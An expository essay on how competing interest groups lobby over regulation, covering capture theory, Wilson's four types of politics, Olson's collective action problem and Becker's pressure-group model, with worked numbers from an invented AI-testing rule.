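# Competing Interest Groups and Unequal Lobbying over Regulation

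## Who gains and who pays when a regulator sets a rule

Regulation is the making and enforcing of binding rules for private conduct, usually by an agency that a legislature has set up. These rules nearly always shift money from some people to others. A limit on factory smoke costs the factory's owners money and reduces the smoke that people downwind breathe. Requiring barbers to have a license raises both the earnings of licensed barbers and the price of a haircut. People or firms with a shared stake in a rule are an interest group, even if they have not organized, and much of the politics of regulation consists of these groups competing for the regulator's favor.

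Interest groups rarely compete on equal terms. An interest is concentrated when a few members each have much to gain or lose, and diffuse when many members each have little to gain or lose. The Princeton political scientist Cameron uses American sugar policy as an example in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. Price supports bring large sums to a handful of growers and add a little to every shopper's bill, so the growers fight hard for the program and most shoppers never notice it. A large literature treats this pattern as general. In *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review*, the legal scholar Elhauge summarizes its claim that small groups with few votes bias lawmaking against large groups with many, which looks paradoxical in a democracy.

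Two Chicago economists gave the claim much of its modern form. Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), put that argument into equations and found that a regulator who wants votes will not give any single group everything it wants, because the people who lose from a rule can also vote.

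### What groups want and how they pursue it

Some groups want a weaker rule, or none. When the US Department of Education moved to cut off student loans to schools whose students did not graduate or find work, for-profit schools fought the rule because it threatened to close them. Other groups want the state to hold back their rivals. Stigler listed four things an industry can seek: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new firms, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. The drawback of a cash subsidy is that every newcomer to the industry can claim a share. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, but $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if the existing refiners could have kept it to themselves. Texas and Louisiana curbed a substitute for rail in the early 1930s by letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds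 if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

Other groups want stricter protection, such as unions that press for safer workplaces and environmental organizations that press for cleaner air. An outsider cannot always tell such protection from a barrier to rivals. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that a tough new standard raises the costs of new firms relative to old ones if it exempts existing plants.

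The most familiar way to pursue any of these aims is to pay politicians or regulators. Stigler argues that a political party needs votes and resources, and that an industry can supply the resources as campaign money, fund-raising or paid work for party members. He suspected that much of the payment happens outside politics. He conjectured that so many legislators are lawyers because everyone hires lawyers, so a client can enrich a congressman's firm without bribing anyone. Regulators do not run for office, but Peltzman counts later jobs for former regulators as a possible form of payment.

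Groups also supply information. Officials decide on matters they only partly understand, so a group with good data can change what they believe. It can also give a legislator a respectable reason for a vote already promised. Votes are another resource, and groups with money often lack them. Cameron notes, for example, that Apple had a net income of $39.5 billion in 2014 but fewer than 100,000 employees. The National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, is unusual in having both rich manufacturers and a mass membership behind it. A group that loses before the agency can also ask a court to strike down the rule.

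### The chain from legislature to firm

A legislature usually passes a statute that sets a goal, such as clean air or safe drugs, and leaves the details to a regulator, which in turn directs the firms. Control weakens at each step because the regulator knows the industry better than the legislature does, and the firm knows its own costs and hazards better than the regulator does. A group can lobby the legislature for a friendlier statute or lobby the agency over how to apply the existing one. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for conflating the two, since legislators and agency officials have different incentives.

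A regulator is captured when it serves an interest group at the expense of the goal it was given. Critics of agencies use the word readily, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue for a stricter standard. By their definition, the industry must have repeatedly and deliberately turned regulation away from the public interest, and profiting from a rule is not enough. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

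Stigler found that states with longer rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railroads less, allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese observe that states with long hauls may also be sparsely populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people where fewer people live, so regulators who cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern.

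Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by the harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the rule's benefit to the public but doesn't eliminate it. They think weak capture may be fairly common. They add that a union or an activist group that values safety more than the public does can also capture regulation.

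### Wilson's four cases

The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory too simple, and his edited book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) examined nine regulatory programs to look for other explanations. Its best-known idea, as DeLong (1982) describes it in *Models of Regulation*, is to sort rules by whether their benefits and their costs each fall on few people or many. Wilson argued that each combination produces its own kind of politics.

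| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Airline routes and fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board |
| Interest group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety rules |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | US car safety laws of the 1960s |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 |

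From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. In 1971 Stigler remarked that it had not let in a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) since its founding. Wilson expected such an industry and its agency to keep out of view so that the people who pay would not organize. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) sets out this and Wilson's other predictions. Carpenter and Moss consider the board probably the closest thing in America to a proven case of capture, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' intent incomplete. Cameron holds that Congress meant the board to protect the airlines from the start. If he is right, the board was pursuing the goal it had been given, and the airlines had already won in Congress.

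Workplace safety sets unions against employers. When both sides are concentrated like this, Wilson expected neither to win permanently. Each keeps trying to renegotiate the rule by recruiting allies and going to court. The balance between them can still shift over time. Cameron notes that the decline of private-sector unions has changed the politics of workplace safety.

Wilson cited the car safety laws, which Congress passed over business objections, as evidence that organized business does not always get its way. The name "entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who organizes people who each have little at stake. According to Gustavsson, Wilson expected such campaigns to pick a villain and resist compromise, because a moderate bill loses the moral appeal that rallies support. Cameron is more pessimistic about their chances. He thinks such proposals usually fail unless someone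 organizes the beneficiaries, and that the opponents' best response to a scandal or disaster is to call for more study until the public loses interest.

The Sherman Act forbids cartels and monopolization across the whole economy, so neither its gains nor its costs are confined to one industry. Cameron credits Wilson with this classification. Because there is no organized group on either side, such a law depends mostly on what the public thinks government should do.

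The scheme has known weaknesses. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked how to apply it when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Cameron objects that this distribution is itself a product of politics, and he prefers to sort issues by which side has organized. His approach is probably the better guide to tactics, but it takes as given which side has organized, and a theory of lobbying has to explain that.

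### An invented rule for testing AI models

An invented case, of the entrepreneurial kind, makes the stakes easier to compare. Suppose a regulator must choose the strictness *s* of outside testing for AI models, from 0 (no testing) to 10. One unit of money is $10 million a year. The public, 100 million people, gains

40*s* − 2*s*²

and five equal developers together pay

2*s*².

Each further step of strictness adds less to the public's gain than the step before it, and costs the developers more.

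| Strictness *s* | Public gains | Per person | Developers pay | Per developer | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $720 million | $7.20 | $80 million | $16 million | $640 million |
| 5 | $1.5 billion | $15 | $500 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 8 | $1.92 billion | $19.20 | $1.28 billion | $256 million | $640 million |
| 10 | $2 billion | $20 | $2 billion | $400 million | $0 |

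Total benefit is the public's gain minus the developers' cost, or 40*s* − 4*s*². It rises as long as a little more strictness is worth more to the public than it costs the developers. It is greatest at *s* = 5, where the public's marginal gain, 40 − 4*s*, equals the developers' marginal cost, 4*s*. There the public gains $1.5 billion, or $15 each, and the developers pay $500 million, or $100 million each. This total assumes that a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

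Neither group wants *s* = 5. The developers would choose 0, and the public would choose 10 if it ignored the developers' costs. At 10, the developers' losses would cancel the public's entire gain. If the developers deliberately got the rule down to 2, that would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Testing would still do $640 million of good, but $360 million less than it could.

Moving one step, from 5 down to 4, would save the developers $180 million and cost the public $220 million, so the change is a bad one. But each developer would save $36 million, and each member of the public would lose $2.20. *Special Interest Politics*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, gives a similar example in which a pollution rule costs ten companies $8 million each and brings every American $10. The benefits total about $3 billion (misprinted as trillion in the chapter) and the costs total $80 million,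 but the companies are still likely to lobby much harder than the public.

The type of politics also depends on the starting point, and Gustavsson complained that Wilson never settled whether to measure gains and losses from the present rule or from no rule at all. Suppose testing is already at 8 and the developers ask for 5. Measured from the present rule, they are seeking a concentrated benefit at diffuse cost, which is client politics, even though the issue and the parties are the same. The change would raise total benefit from $640 million to $1 billion, so a concentrated interest can also lobby for a better rule.

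The numbers are not enough to predict the final rule, because it depends on who organizes and how their effort affects policy. Five developers can easily agree to hire lobbyists, while each of 100 million people can leave the effort to somebody else. Money might win a legislator's support, and a technical report might change the regulator's mind, but either might achieve nothing. If someone does organize on the public's behalf, the developers might settle for a stricter rule or just spend more.

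## Why small groups organize more easily than large ones

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the members of a large group will usually do nothing to advance an interest they share, even if every member is rational, selfish and convinced of the goal. Social scientists had long assumed that people with a shared interest would act together to advance it, much as one person acts to advance his own.

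His conclusion rests on three premises: nobody can feasibly exclude members who did not help pay for the shared benefit, one member's contribution barely changes the outcome, and each member acts for his or her own gain. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) applies this reasoning to farmers who want a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby still gets the higher price if the tariff passes, and his dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. So he keeps his money and leaves the lobbying to others, which economists call free-riding. Every other farmer has the same reason not to pay, so the lobby goes without funds even if they would all be better off paying.

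Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing payment, so the farmer has no reason to fear that others will quit if he does. He pointed to competitive markets, where each firm keeps raising its output although all the firms would earn more if they all held back. He also noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is a powerful motive and nearly everyone benefits from law and order.

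### When one member pays for everyone

A small group can escape this trap if one member gains enough to pay the whole bill. Let *V* be the total gain to the group, *F* the fraction of it that goes to one member, and *C* the cost of obtaining it. That member comes out ahead by paying for everything if

*FV* > *C*.

If the five developers in the invented testing-rule example got strictness cut from 5 to 3⅓, they would save $278 million a year, or $55.6 million each, and the public would lose $389 million, or $3.89 per person. If a $20 million campaign is sure to bring about the cut, one developer can pay for all of it and still be $35.6 million ahead after a year, even if the other four pay nothing. The campaign would be worth the money to that developer even with a 40 percent chance of success. A citizen who spent the same $20 million to defend the rule would save only $3.89.

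Contributing money is no better for the citizen. If $20 million protects $389 million, each dollar protects about $19 for the public, but the contributor's share of that is about 0.00002 cents.

Olson used this calculation to sort groups into three types. He called a group privileged if at least one member would gain from paying the entire cost, as any of the developers would here. If the campaign cost $100 million instead, no developer would pay for it alone, but each would gladly pay $20 million if the others did, and each would notice if one dropped out. Olson called this an intermediate group, and he thought theory could not predict whether its members would strike a deal or each hold out for a better one. The citizens are a latent group, in which no member notices whether any other contributes.

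As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, and a few members are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost among themselves. Organizing also costs more. For example, contacting 100 million citizens at 50 cents each would cost $50 million before any lobbying began.

Even a small group tends to spend less than would serve it best. A member acting alone stops spending when its share *F* of the group's extra gain equals the extra cost, but the group would benefit from more spending until the full extra gain equaled that cost. For example, a developer will refuse to spend another $10 million to save the industry $30 million if its own share of the saving is just $6 million.

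Unequal stakes make action more likely but put the burden on the biggest member. If one developer bore 60 percent of the testing costs and the others 10 percent each, a $40 million campaign would save the largest developer $167 million and the others $27.8 million apiece, so only the largest would pay for it alone. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He found the pattern in the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for American industry, where about 5 percent of the members supplied about half the money.

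### How large lobbies survive

Olson explained the existence of large lobbies by selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Some unions, for example, made membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association published scientific journals. Farm organizations deducted dues from the rebates that farmers earned at affiliated cooperatives and insurance companies. In Olson's view, people joined for these private benefits, and the lobbying was a by-product.

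The Farm Bureau, then the largest American farm organization, began with government help. Under a 1914 law, the government shared the cost of "county agents" who taught farmers better methods, and many states funded agents only in counties that had formed a farmers' association. Those associations grew into a national lobby. By contrast, the National Farmers Organization tried, with great difficulty, to recruit members without selling them insurance or other services. Its attempts to raise prices by withholding crops had failed when Olson wrote. He said that if it ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, its success would tend to refute his theory.

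Not every group can find such an incentive. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no job to make conditional on membership. Olson concluded that collective action tends to favor people who are already well placed.

Olson cited counts of American lobbies as evidence that small groups organize more easily. On one list, 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had few organizations or none, despite their numbers. But Olson did not think business always wins. An industry with a few firms can organize over its own tariff or tax break, while the business community as a whole is also a latent group. As evidence, he cited the business community's failure to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare laws.

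These counts fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of group size, since a trade association's members are usually richer than consumers as well as fewer. The theory also assumes a shared benefit, which does not always exist. A firm that lobbies for its own exemption is a group of one and has no free-riding problem, as Olson noted. Firms that want different rules may not share an interest at all, even if there are few of them.

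### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the number of people while holding their wealth constant. In the standard design, each participant divides some tokens between a private account, which pays only the owner, and a group account, which pays every member whether or not that member gave anything. If a token pays its owner one cent in the private account but pays each member 0.3 cents in the group account, a selfish participant gives nothing. Yet a group of four would collect 1.2 cents for each token given, so the four together earn the most if everyone gives everything. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's prediction for such cases became known as the "zero contribution thesis."

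Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 over ten rounds. Each token contributed paid every member either 0.30 or 0.75 cents, and people contributed more when the return was higher. At the same return, groups of 10 contributed as much as groups of 4, if anything slightly more. Larger groups contributed less only when each member's return fell as the group grew.

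Ten people are still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom earned extra course credit and made one decision every few days. At the 0.30 return, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no visible difference. The groups of 100 put roughly 30 to 40 percent of their tokens into the group account, even though 35 to 45 percent of members failed to log in during the later rounds and the software recorded their contributions as zero. Contributions were higher still in three sessions with 40 people and real money.

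This is good evidence against the idea that group size alone destroys cooperation. It is weaker evidence against Olson, who argued that large groups struggle because each member's share becomes tiny. Holding the individual return at 0.30 prevents that, and it also makes cooperation far more valuable in a larger group. A token given to a group of four produces 1.2 cents in total, while one given to a group of 100 produces 30 cents.

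Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, tested conditions closer to Olson's case. They linked four German laboratories to form groups of up to 100 and cut the return on contributions to as little as two cents per euro. Each person had €1.20 to divide in each of ten rounds.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | Return to whole group per euro given | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average, all rounds |
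| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that these results clearly contradict Olson. People gave well above zero even when their own return was almost nothing, so the premise that members act only for their own gain is false for many people. But another comparison in the table supports Olson. A euro contributed produced €2 in total both in the group of 8 and in the group of 100 with the lower return. Dividing that €2 among 100 people instead of 8 cut average contributions by half, from 26.9 to 13.4 percent, and by the last round the larger group was giving 3.7 percent. A lobby has to raise money year after year, so this decline suggests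 that goodwill may be an unreliable source of funding.

The lowest return in these experiments was also high by political standards. In the testing example, a citizen's return on a dollar is about 1/100,000 of two cents. A developer's return on a dollar is about $2.78, so a developer has no reason to free-ride unless it expects another developer to pay.

Experiments also support Olson's remedy. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues let participants punish one another, which works as a selective incentive against free-riders. Punishment remained effective in groups of 40 as long as each member's return did not fall, and it improved efficiency more than in groups of 4. Unlike a hundred million citizens, however, members of a 40-person group can still see what the others gave.

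### When larger groups do better

Olson mostly asked whether a group would act at all. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray asked which of several competing groups would win. In their model, a group's chance of winning equals its share of the groups' total effort.

Two conditions can give the larger group the advantage. First, members do not use up each other's benefit. If a thousand more people move into a valley, cleaner air is still worth as much to each resident, so the newcomers add effort without reducing anyone's stake. Second, each additional hour of effort is harder than the last. A thousand people who each give an hour then bear less total hardship than ten people who each give a hundred. Esteban and Ray found that if hardship rises at least as steeply as the square of effort, the larger group does at least as well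 even when its members must divide a fixed prize.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose *N* members divide a prize worth *V*, and effort *a* costs a member *ka*²/2. Let *p* be the group's chance of winning and *A* the total effort of all groups. Each member adds effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

(*V*/*N*)(1 − *p*)/*A* = *ka*.

Because the members make equal efforts, *a* = *pA*/*N*. Substituting this makes *N* cancel from both sides, leaving

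*V*(1 − *p*) = *kpA*².

Each member of a larger group has a smaller stake, but the group spreads the work over more people. With this cost curve, the two effects exactly offset each other, so only the total stake matters. If developers and citizens all faced this cost curve in a fight over the cut in testing, the citizens would win 54 percent of the time because they have more at stake in total.

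This result depends heavily on the shape of the cost curve. By the same equations, the developers' efforts would cost them about $6.9 million, while the efforts of all 100 million citizens together would cost about 48 cents. Each citizen would do almost nothing, at almost no cost, and even the smallest effort would count. That may be a reasonable description of voting, which Olson thought people do because the cost is too small to notice, or of signing a petition. It does not fit a campaign that must hire lawyers and analysts before its first dollar has any effect. Esteban and Ray's result therefore limits Olson's claim most where politicians respond to many small acts, and least where influence requires a paid organization.

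Protest lies somewhere in between, because attending takes an afternoon but doesn't require an office. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in Germany, run before protests that each faced a counterprotest. Supporters were given either a low or a high official estimate of the turnout on each side. When supporters of the right-leaning movement expected their own side to be larger, they became less willing to attend, as free-riding would predict. Supporters of the left-leaning movement became more willing. The size of the opposing crowd had no effect on either group. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left, where people seem to have valued taking part alongside others. If so, a larger crowd can itself be a reward for attending, available only to those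 who come.

### How diffuse interests organize anyway

Thousands of environmental, consumer and civil rights organizations lobby for benefits they cannot limit to their members. Many never solved the free-riding problem, because outsiders funded them. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed national associations in Washington and found, in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), that most citizen groups had started with money from a patron such as a foundation, a wealthy individual or a government agency. Business associations had relied on such help much less often.

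A patron replaces millions of small decisions to contribute with one large one. The patron must care about other people, a cause or prestige, because a donor who gives $20 million to defend the testing rule still saves only $3.89. Philanthropists who fund AI safety advocates are patrons of this kind. A group funded this way depends on what a few donors want, and the people it claims to represent may have no say.

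Other writers stressed the political entrepreneur, who organizes a group in return for a career, an office or influence. In an appendix he added in 1971, Olson welcomed the idea but thought it changed little for large groups. An entrepreneur can help a small group by proposing a fair division of costs and saving bargaining time. But an entrepreneur who wants to organize a latent group still has to find a selective incentive. Olson accepted one important exception. A politician who wants votes may champion unorganized consumers, who need only vote to reward him. Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics, which includes campaigners for car safety, relies on much the same mechanism.

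Olson's theory explains moral motives less well, and he conceded that it was not sufficient for religious and philanthropic lobbies. One could extend it to them by counting the warm feeling of having done one's part as a selective incentive, because only contributors get it. But Olson saw that if every motive counts as private gain, no behavior could refute the theory. It seems better to say that some people give for moral reasons and to ask how many do and how much they give.

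The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) that a few unusually committed and resourceful people can often supply a good for everyone else. Those people must exist and be able to find one another, but the average member's incentive may not matter. A larger population is more likely to contain enough of them. Suppose defending the testing rule costs $20 million however many people it protects. In a country of 100 million, 100 donors giving $200,000 each would be enough, which is one citizen in a million. The same rate of commitment in a country of 10 million would yield ten donors and $2 million.

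In a footnote, Olson had noted a related case in which one member gains enough to pay and millions of others then join the group at no extra cost, but he dismissed it as too rare to matter. Marwell and Oliver's argument applies more widely because their contributors can differ greatly in wealth and commitment. It works best when the cost does not grow with the number of beneficiaries, which is roughly true of a campaign to change one law. The $20 million in the example would no longer be enough if an opponent could outspend the donors.

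### Do diffuse interests lose?

Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, offers the most direct challenge to the conclusion people draw from Olson. His *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues that diffuse interests often win. Drawing on cases from consumer protection, retailing, credit, medicines and farming in several countries, he contends that the hard part of influencing policy is showing that a demand is legitimate, and that organizing is secondary. An industry that asks for a favor arouses suspicion because it stands to profit, a handicap that demands on behalf of consumers or patients do not have.

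Trumbull argues that diffuse interests win through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and sometimes firms rally around a story that ties a policy to the public interest, such as protecting people from harm or giving more of them access to a product. He used this account to explain why industry had less influence than many people suppose over American drug policy and European farm policy.

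A defender of Olson can reply that these coalitions include regulators, who have staff and budgets, and firms, which have concentrated stakes. A victory for such a coalition does not show that consumers organized themselves, and it may not show that they were the reason it won. The choice of cases also matters, because historians can study a fight over drug safety only if it took place. When shoppers never notice that a quota has raised the price of sugar, there is no campaign to study, so their loss is not recorded as a defeat.

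Winning is also hard to define. Suppose the developers in the testing example wanted no testing and ended up with strictness 3⅓. Newspapers might report that the public had beaten a powerful industry, and the public would be $1.11 billion better off than with no testing. But it would be $389 million worse off than under the best rule, and case studies seldom include that comparison.

Still, these replies support a narrower theory than the popular one. Olson explained who will organize, and he accepted that votes can protect people who do not. If regulators, politicians and friendly firms regularly act for consumers who have no lobby, counting the lobbyists on each side is a poor way to predict the rule. The outcome also depends on how each side's effort changes the other's.

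## Becker's model of pressure against pressure

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) is the best-known model of how each side's effort affects the other's. Becker, a Chicago economist, argued that a group succeeds if it organizes better than its opponents, even if it organizes badly. He also argued that opponents fight hardest against wasteful policies. If so, competition between groups should eliminate the worst policies, and lobbying should do less damage than Olson's theory might suggest.

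### How pressure becomes policy

The model has two groups, one that pays for a policy and one that benefits from it. The simplest case is a tax that finances a subsidy. Both groups spend money on lobbying officials and persuading voters, and this spending produces pressure. Becker and the economist Casey Mulligan give a compact version of the model in a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021). Let *A* be the payers' political spending, *B* the beneficiaries' political spending, and *T* the amount the government transfers from payers to beneficiaries. Then

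*T* = *F*(*θA*, *λB*).

*F* is called the influence function. More pressure from the payers lowers *T*, more pressure from the beneficiaries raises it, and each extra dollar on either side has a smaller effect than the one before. *θ* and *λ* measure how much pressure each group gets from a dollar. The function represents the whole political process, including elections, committee votes and agency decisions. Bullock (2008), in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, likens the government in this model to a machine with no will of its own.

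The budget links the two groups, because every dollar of subsidy has to come from the payers. But each dollar transferred costs the payers more than a dollar and is worth less than a dollar to the beneficiaries, because people change their behavior to avoid a tax or qualify for a subsidy, for example by working fewer hours. If the last dollar transferred costs the payers 1 + *d* dollars and is worth 1 − *e* dollars to the beneficiaries, its deadweight cost is *d* + *e*. Becker and Mulligan assume that *d* and *e* rise as the transfer grows.

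The model still applies to a regulation that moves no money through the budget if one treats the losers' losses minus the winners' gains as the deadweight cost.

Each group chooses the spending that leaves it best off, given what the other group spends. It therefore stops when its last dollar of political spending brings back exactly one dollar:

−*θF*₁(1 + *d*) = 1 for the payers,

*λF*₂(1 − *e*) = 1 for the beneficiaries.

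Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the changes in the transfer caused by one more unit of pressure from the payers and from the beneficiaries. Suppose *d* is 0.20 and *e* is 0.10. The payers will keep spending until their last dollar cuts the transfer by 83 cents, because each dollar cut from the transfer saves them $1.20. The beneficiaries will stop sooner, when their last dollar raises the transfer by $1.11. When both conditions hold, neither group can gain by changing its spending alone.

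These conditions also show how one group's lobbying provokes the other's. If the beneficiaries lobby harder, the transfer grows and *d* rises, so the payers have more to gain from resisting the next dollar of transfer. They usually spend more in response, though the shape of the influence function can reverse this.

### Who wins, and with which policies

In Becker's model, a group that gets better at producing pressure wins a larger subsidy or a lower tax. Free-riding weakens a group's pressure, but free-riding among its opponents weakens theirs too. A union that collects only half the dues it could use may still win a subsidy if the taxpayers who would finance it raise only a tenth of the money they could use. The model adds to Olson's account of why groups free-ride by showing that a group's poor organization is not enough to predict whether it will lose.

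Deadweight cost makes a dollar of subsidy worth less to the people who want it and more costly to the people who pay for it, so it discourages supporters from lobbying and encourages opponents to lobby. Becker's second proposition, which Bullock quotes, is that "An increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy." Its corollary is that policies that raise efficiency are more likely to pass than policies that lower it.

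A subsidy is also easier to win when many people share its cost, even when nobody free-rides. Suppose a tax of *t* dollars per person has a deadweight cost of *t*²/1,000 dollars per person. Raising $100 million from one million people takes $100 from each and wastes $10 million. Raising it from ten million people takes $10 from each and wastes $1 million. The larger group therefore has less reason to resist the next dollar of tax.

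Some policies have a negative deadweight cost, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. A limit on factory smoke can be one. The winners then have more to fight for, so they have the advantage if both sides are equally good at producing pressure. Becker used this to reconcile two views that economists had treated as rivals, that governments correct market failures and that they favor the politically powerful. In his model, both result from the same competition between groups. The model doesn't guarantee good policy, however, because a much better organized group can still win when the other side has much more at stake.

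### A contest over the testing rule

Becker left the influence function general, so his model does not give the odds in any particular fight. A contest devised by the economist Gordon Tullock is a simple substitute. One side wins Tullock's contest outright, whereas the transfer in Becker's model can be any size. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) note in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that spending turns into influence in a similar way in both models.

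Tullock's contest works like a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. Take again the developers' campaign to cut the invented testing rule from strictness 5 to 3⅓, with $278 million a year at stake for them and $389 million for the public. The gap of $111 million is the deadweight cost of the cut. If the developers spend *x* and the public spends *y*, the public keeps the rule with probability

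*y*/(*x* + *y*).

Let *D* be the developers' stake and *P* the public's. Each side spends until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by one dollar:

*Dy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1 and *Px*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *y*/*x* = *P*/*D*, so each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined stakes. A fully organized public, acting as one player, wins 389/667, or 58 percent, of the time. Without the deadweight cost, the stakes would be equal and each side would win half the time.

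Free-riding makes a group lobby as if its stake were smaller than it is. If the public acts on only a tenth of its stake, it wins 12 percent of the time. It must act on 71 percent of its stake to have even odds. But if free-riding also cut the developers' effective stake to a tenth, the public's chance of winning would return to 58 percent.

More damaging proposals give the public a larger advantage. The table compares four cuts from strictness 5, with stakes in millions of dollars a year.

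| Cut to | Developers save | Public loses | Deadweight cost | Public's chance, fully organized | Public's chance, acting on a tenth of its stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 180 | 220 | 40 | 55% | 11% |
| 3⅓ | 278 | 389 | 111 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 420 | 780 | 360 | 65% | 16% |
| 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 75% | 23% |

Deadweight cost restrains the developers only weakly when the public is badly organized. Abolishing the rule would cost the public three times what it saved the developers, yet the developers would still win 77 percent of the time. Deadweight cost also helps the developers when the rule is too strict. If testing stood at 8 and they asked for 5, they would have $780 million at stake against the public's $420 million, and would win 65 percent of the time even against a fully organized public.

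The public's chance of winning may be lower than a tenth. Hillman and Ursprung show that if each member of a group decides separately what to give, and every dollar is equally hard to part with, the group spends only as much as one member would for their own stake. In the fight over 3⅓, that sets one developer's $55.6 million against one citizen's $3.89, so the public would win about once in 14 million contests. With Esteban and Ray's steeper cost curve, the citizens had a 54 percent chance in the same fight. Under Hillman and Ursprung's assumptions, the developers would also need to spend only about $4 to get their odds, because the public would spend almost nothing. Real lobbying has a minimum price, so the lottery model is a poor guide when one side barely takes part.

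### The cost of the fight itself

Tullock had pointed out in 1967 that people use up time and money fighting over political favors. Economists call the income from such a favor a rent, and the effort to get it rent-seeking. In Tullock's lottery model, two equal rivals for a $100 rent together spend $50 on average, and ten rivals spend $90.

In the fight over 3⅓, the developers spend $68 million and a fully organized public spends $95 million. Together they spend $162 million, more than the $111 million deadweight cost the public is trying to prevent. The developers still have a 42 percent chance of winning, which brings the expected loss to society to $208 million. If the public acts on only a tenth of its stake, the two sides spend $34 million and the expected loss falls to $132 million, even though the developers usually win.

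Organizing the public can still be worthwhile. When the developers want to abolish the rule, full organization cuts the expected loss from $885 million to $625 million. On these numbers, opposition is worth its cost to society only against the most harmful proposals. The calculation treats all lobbying spending as waste, which overstates the loss if some of the money funds studies that give the regulator useful information. It also leaves out demands that an industry never makes because it expects opposition.

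Bullock's simulation of Becker's model similarly shows that a policy with a low deadweight cost can result from very costly lobbying. In his baseline case, a farm subsidy costs consumers and taxpayers $41.93 and brings farmers $34.55, so its deadweight cost is $7.38. But consumers and taxpayers also spend $41.27 on politics and farmers spend $50.15, which leaves both groups worse off than with no subsidy and no lobbying. The farmers can't simply stop lobbying, because the other side's pressure would then push policy against them. Bullock chose the numbers for illustration, so they do not measure real waste.

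Becker, in *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (1985), accepted that a full measure of efficiency should subtract spending on political pressure. He suggested that all groups could gain by agreeing to spend less, and that limits on campaign contributions and the registration of lobbyists may reflect such agreements. He added that economists knew little about how well different political systems reduce this waste. Hillman and Ursprung object that he still left lobbying out when he concluded that redistribution is efficient. Their objection is fair against that broad conclusion, but it does not refute the narrower claim that deadweight cost makes a subsidy harder to win.

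The waste may also be smaller than the lottery suggests. Tullock himself was puzzled that American interest groups seemed to spend so little compared with the favors they won. He thought free-riding within groups was part of the reason.

### Absent opponents and hidden costs

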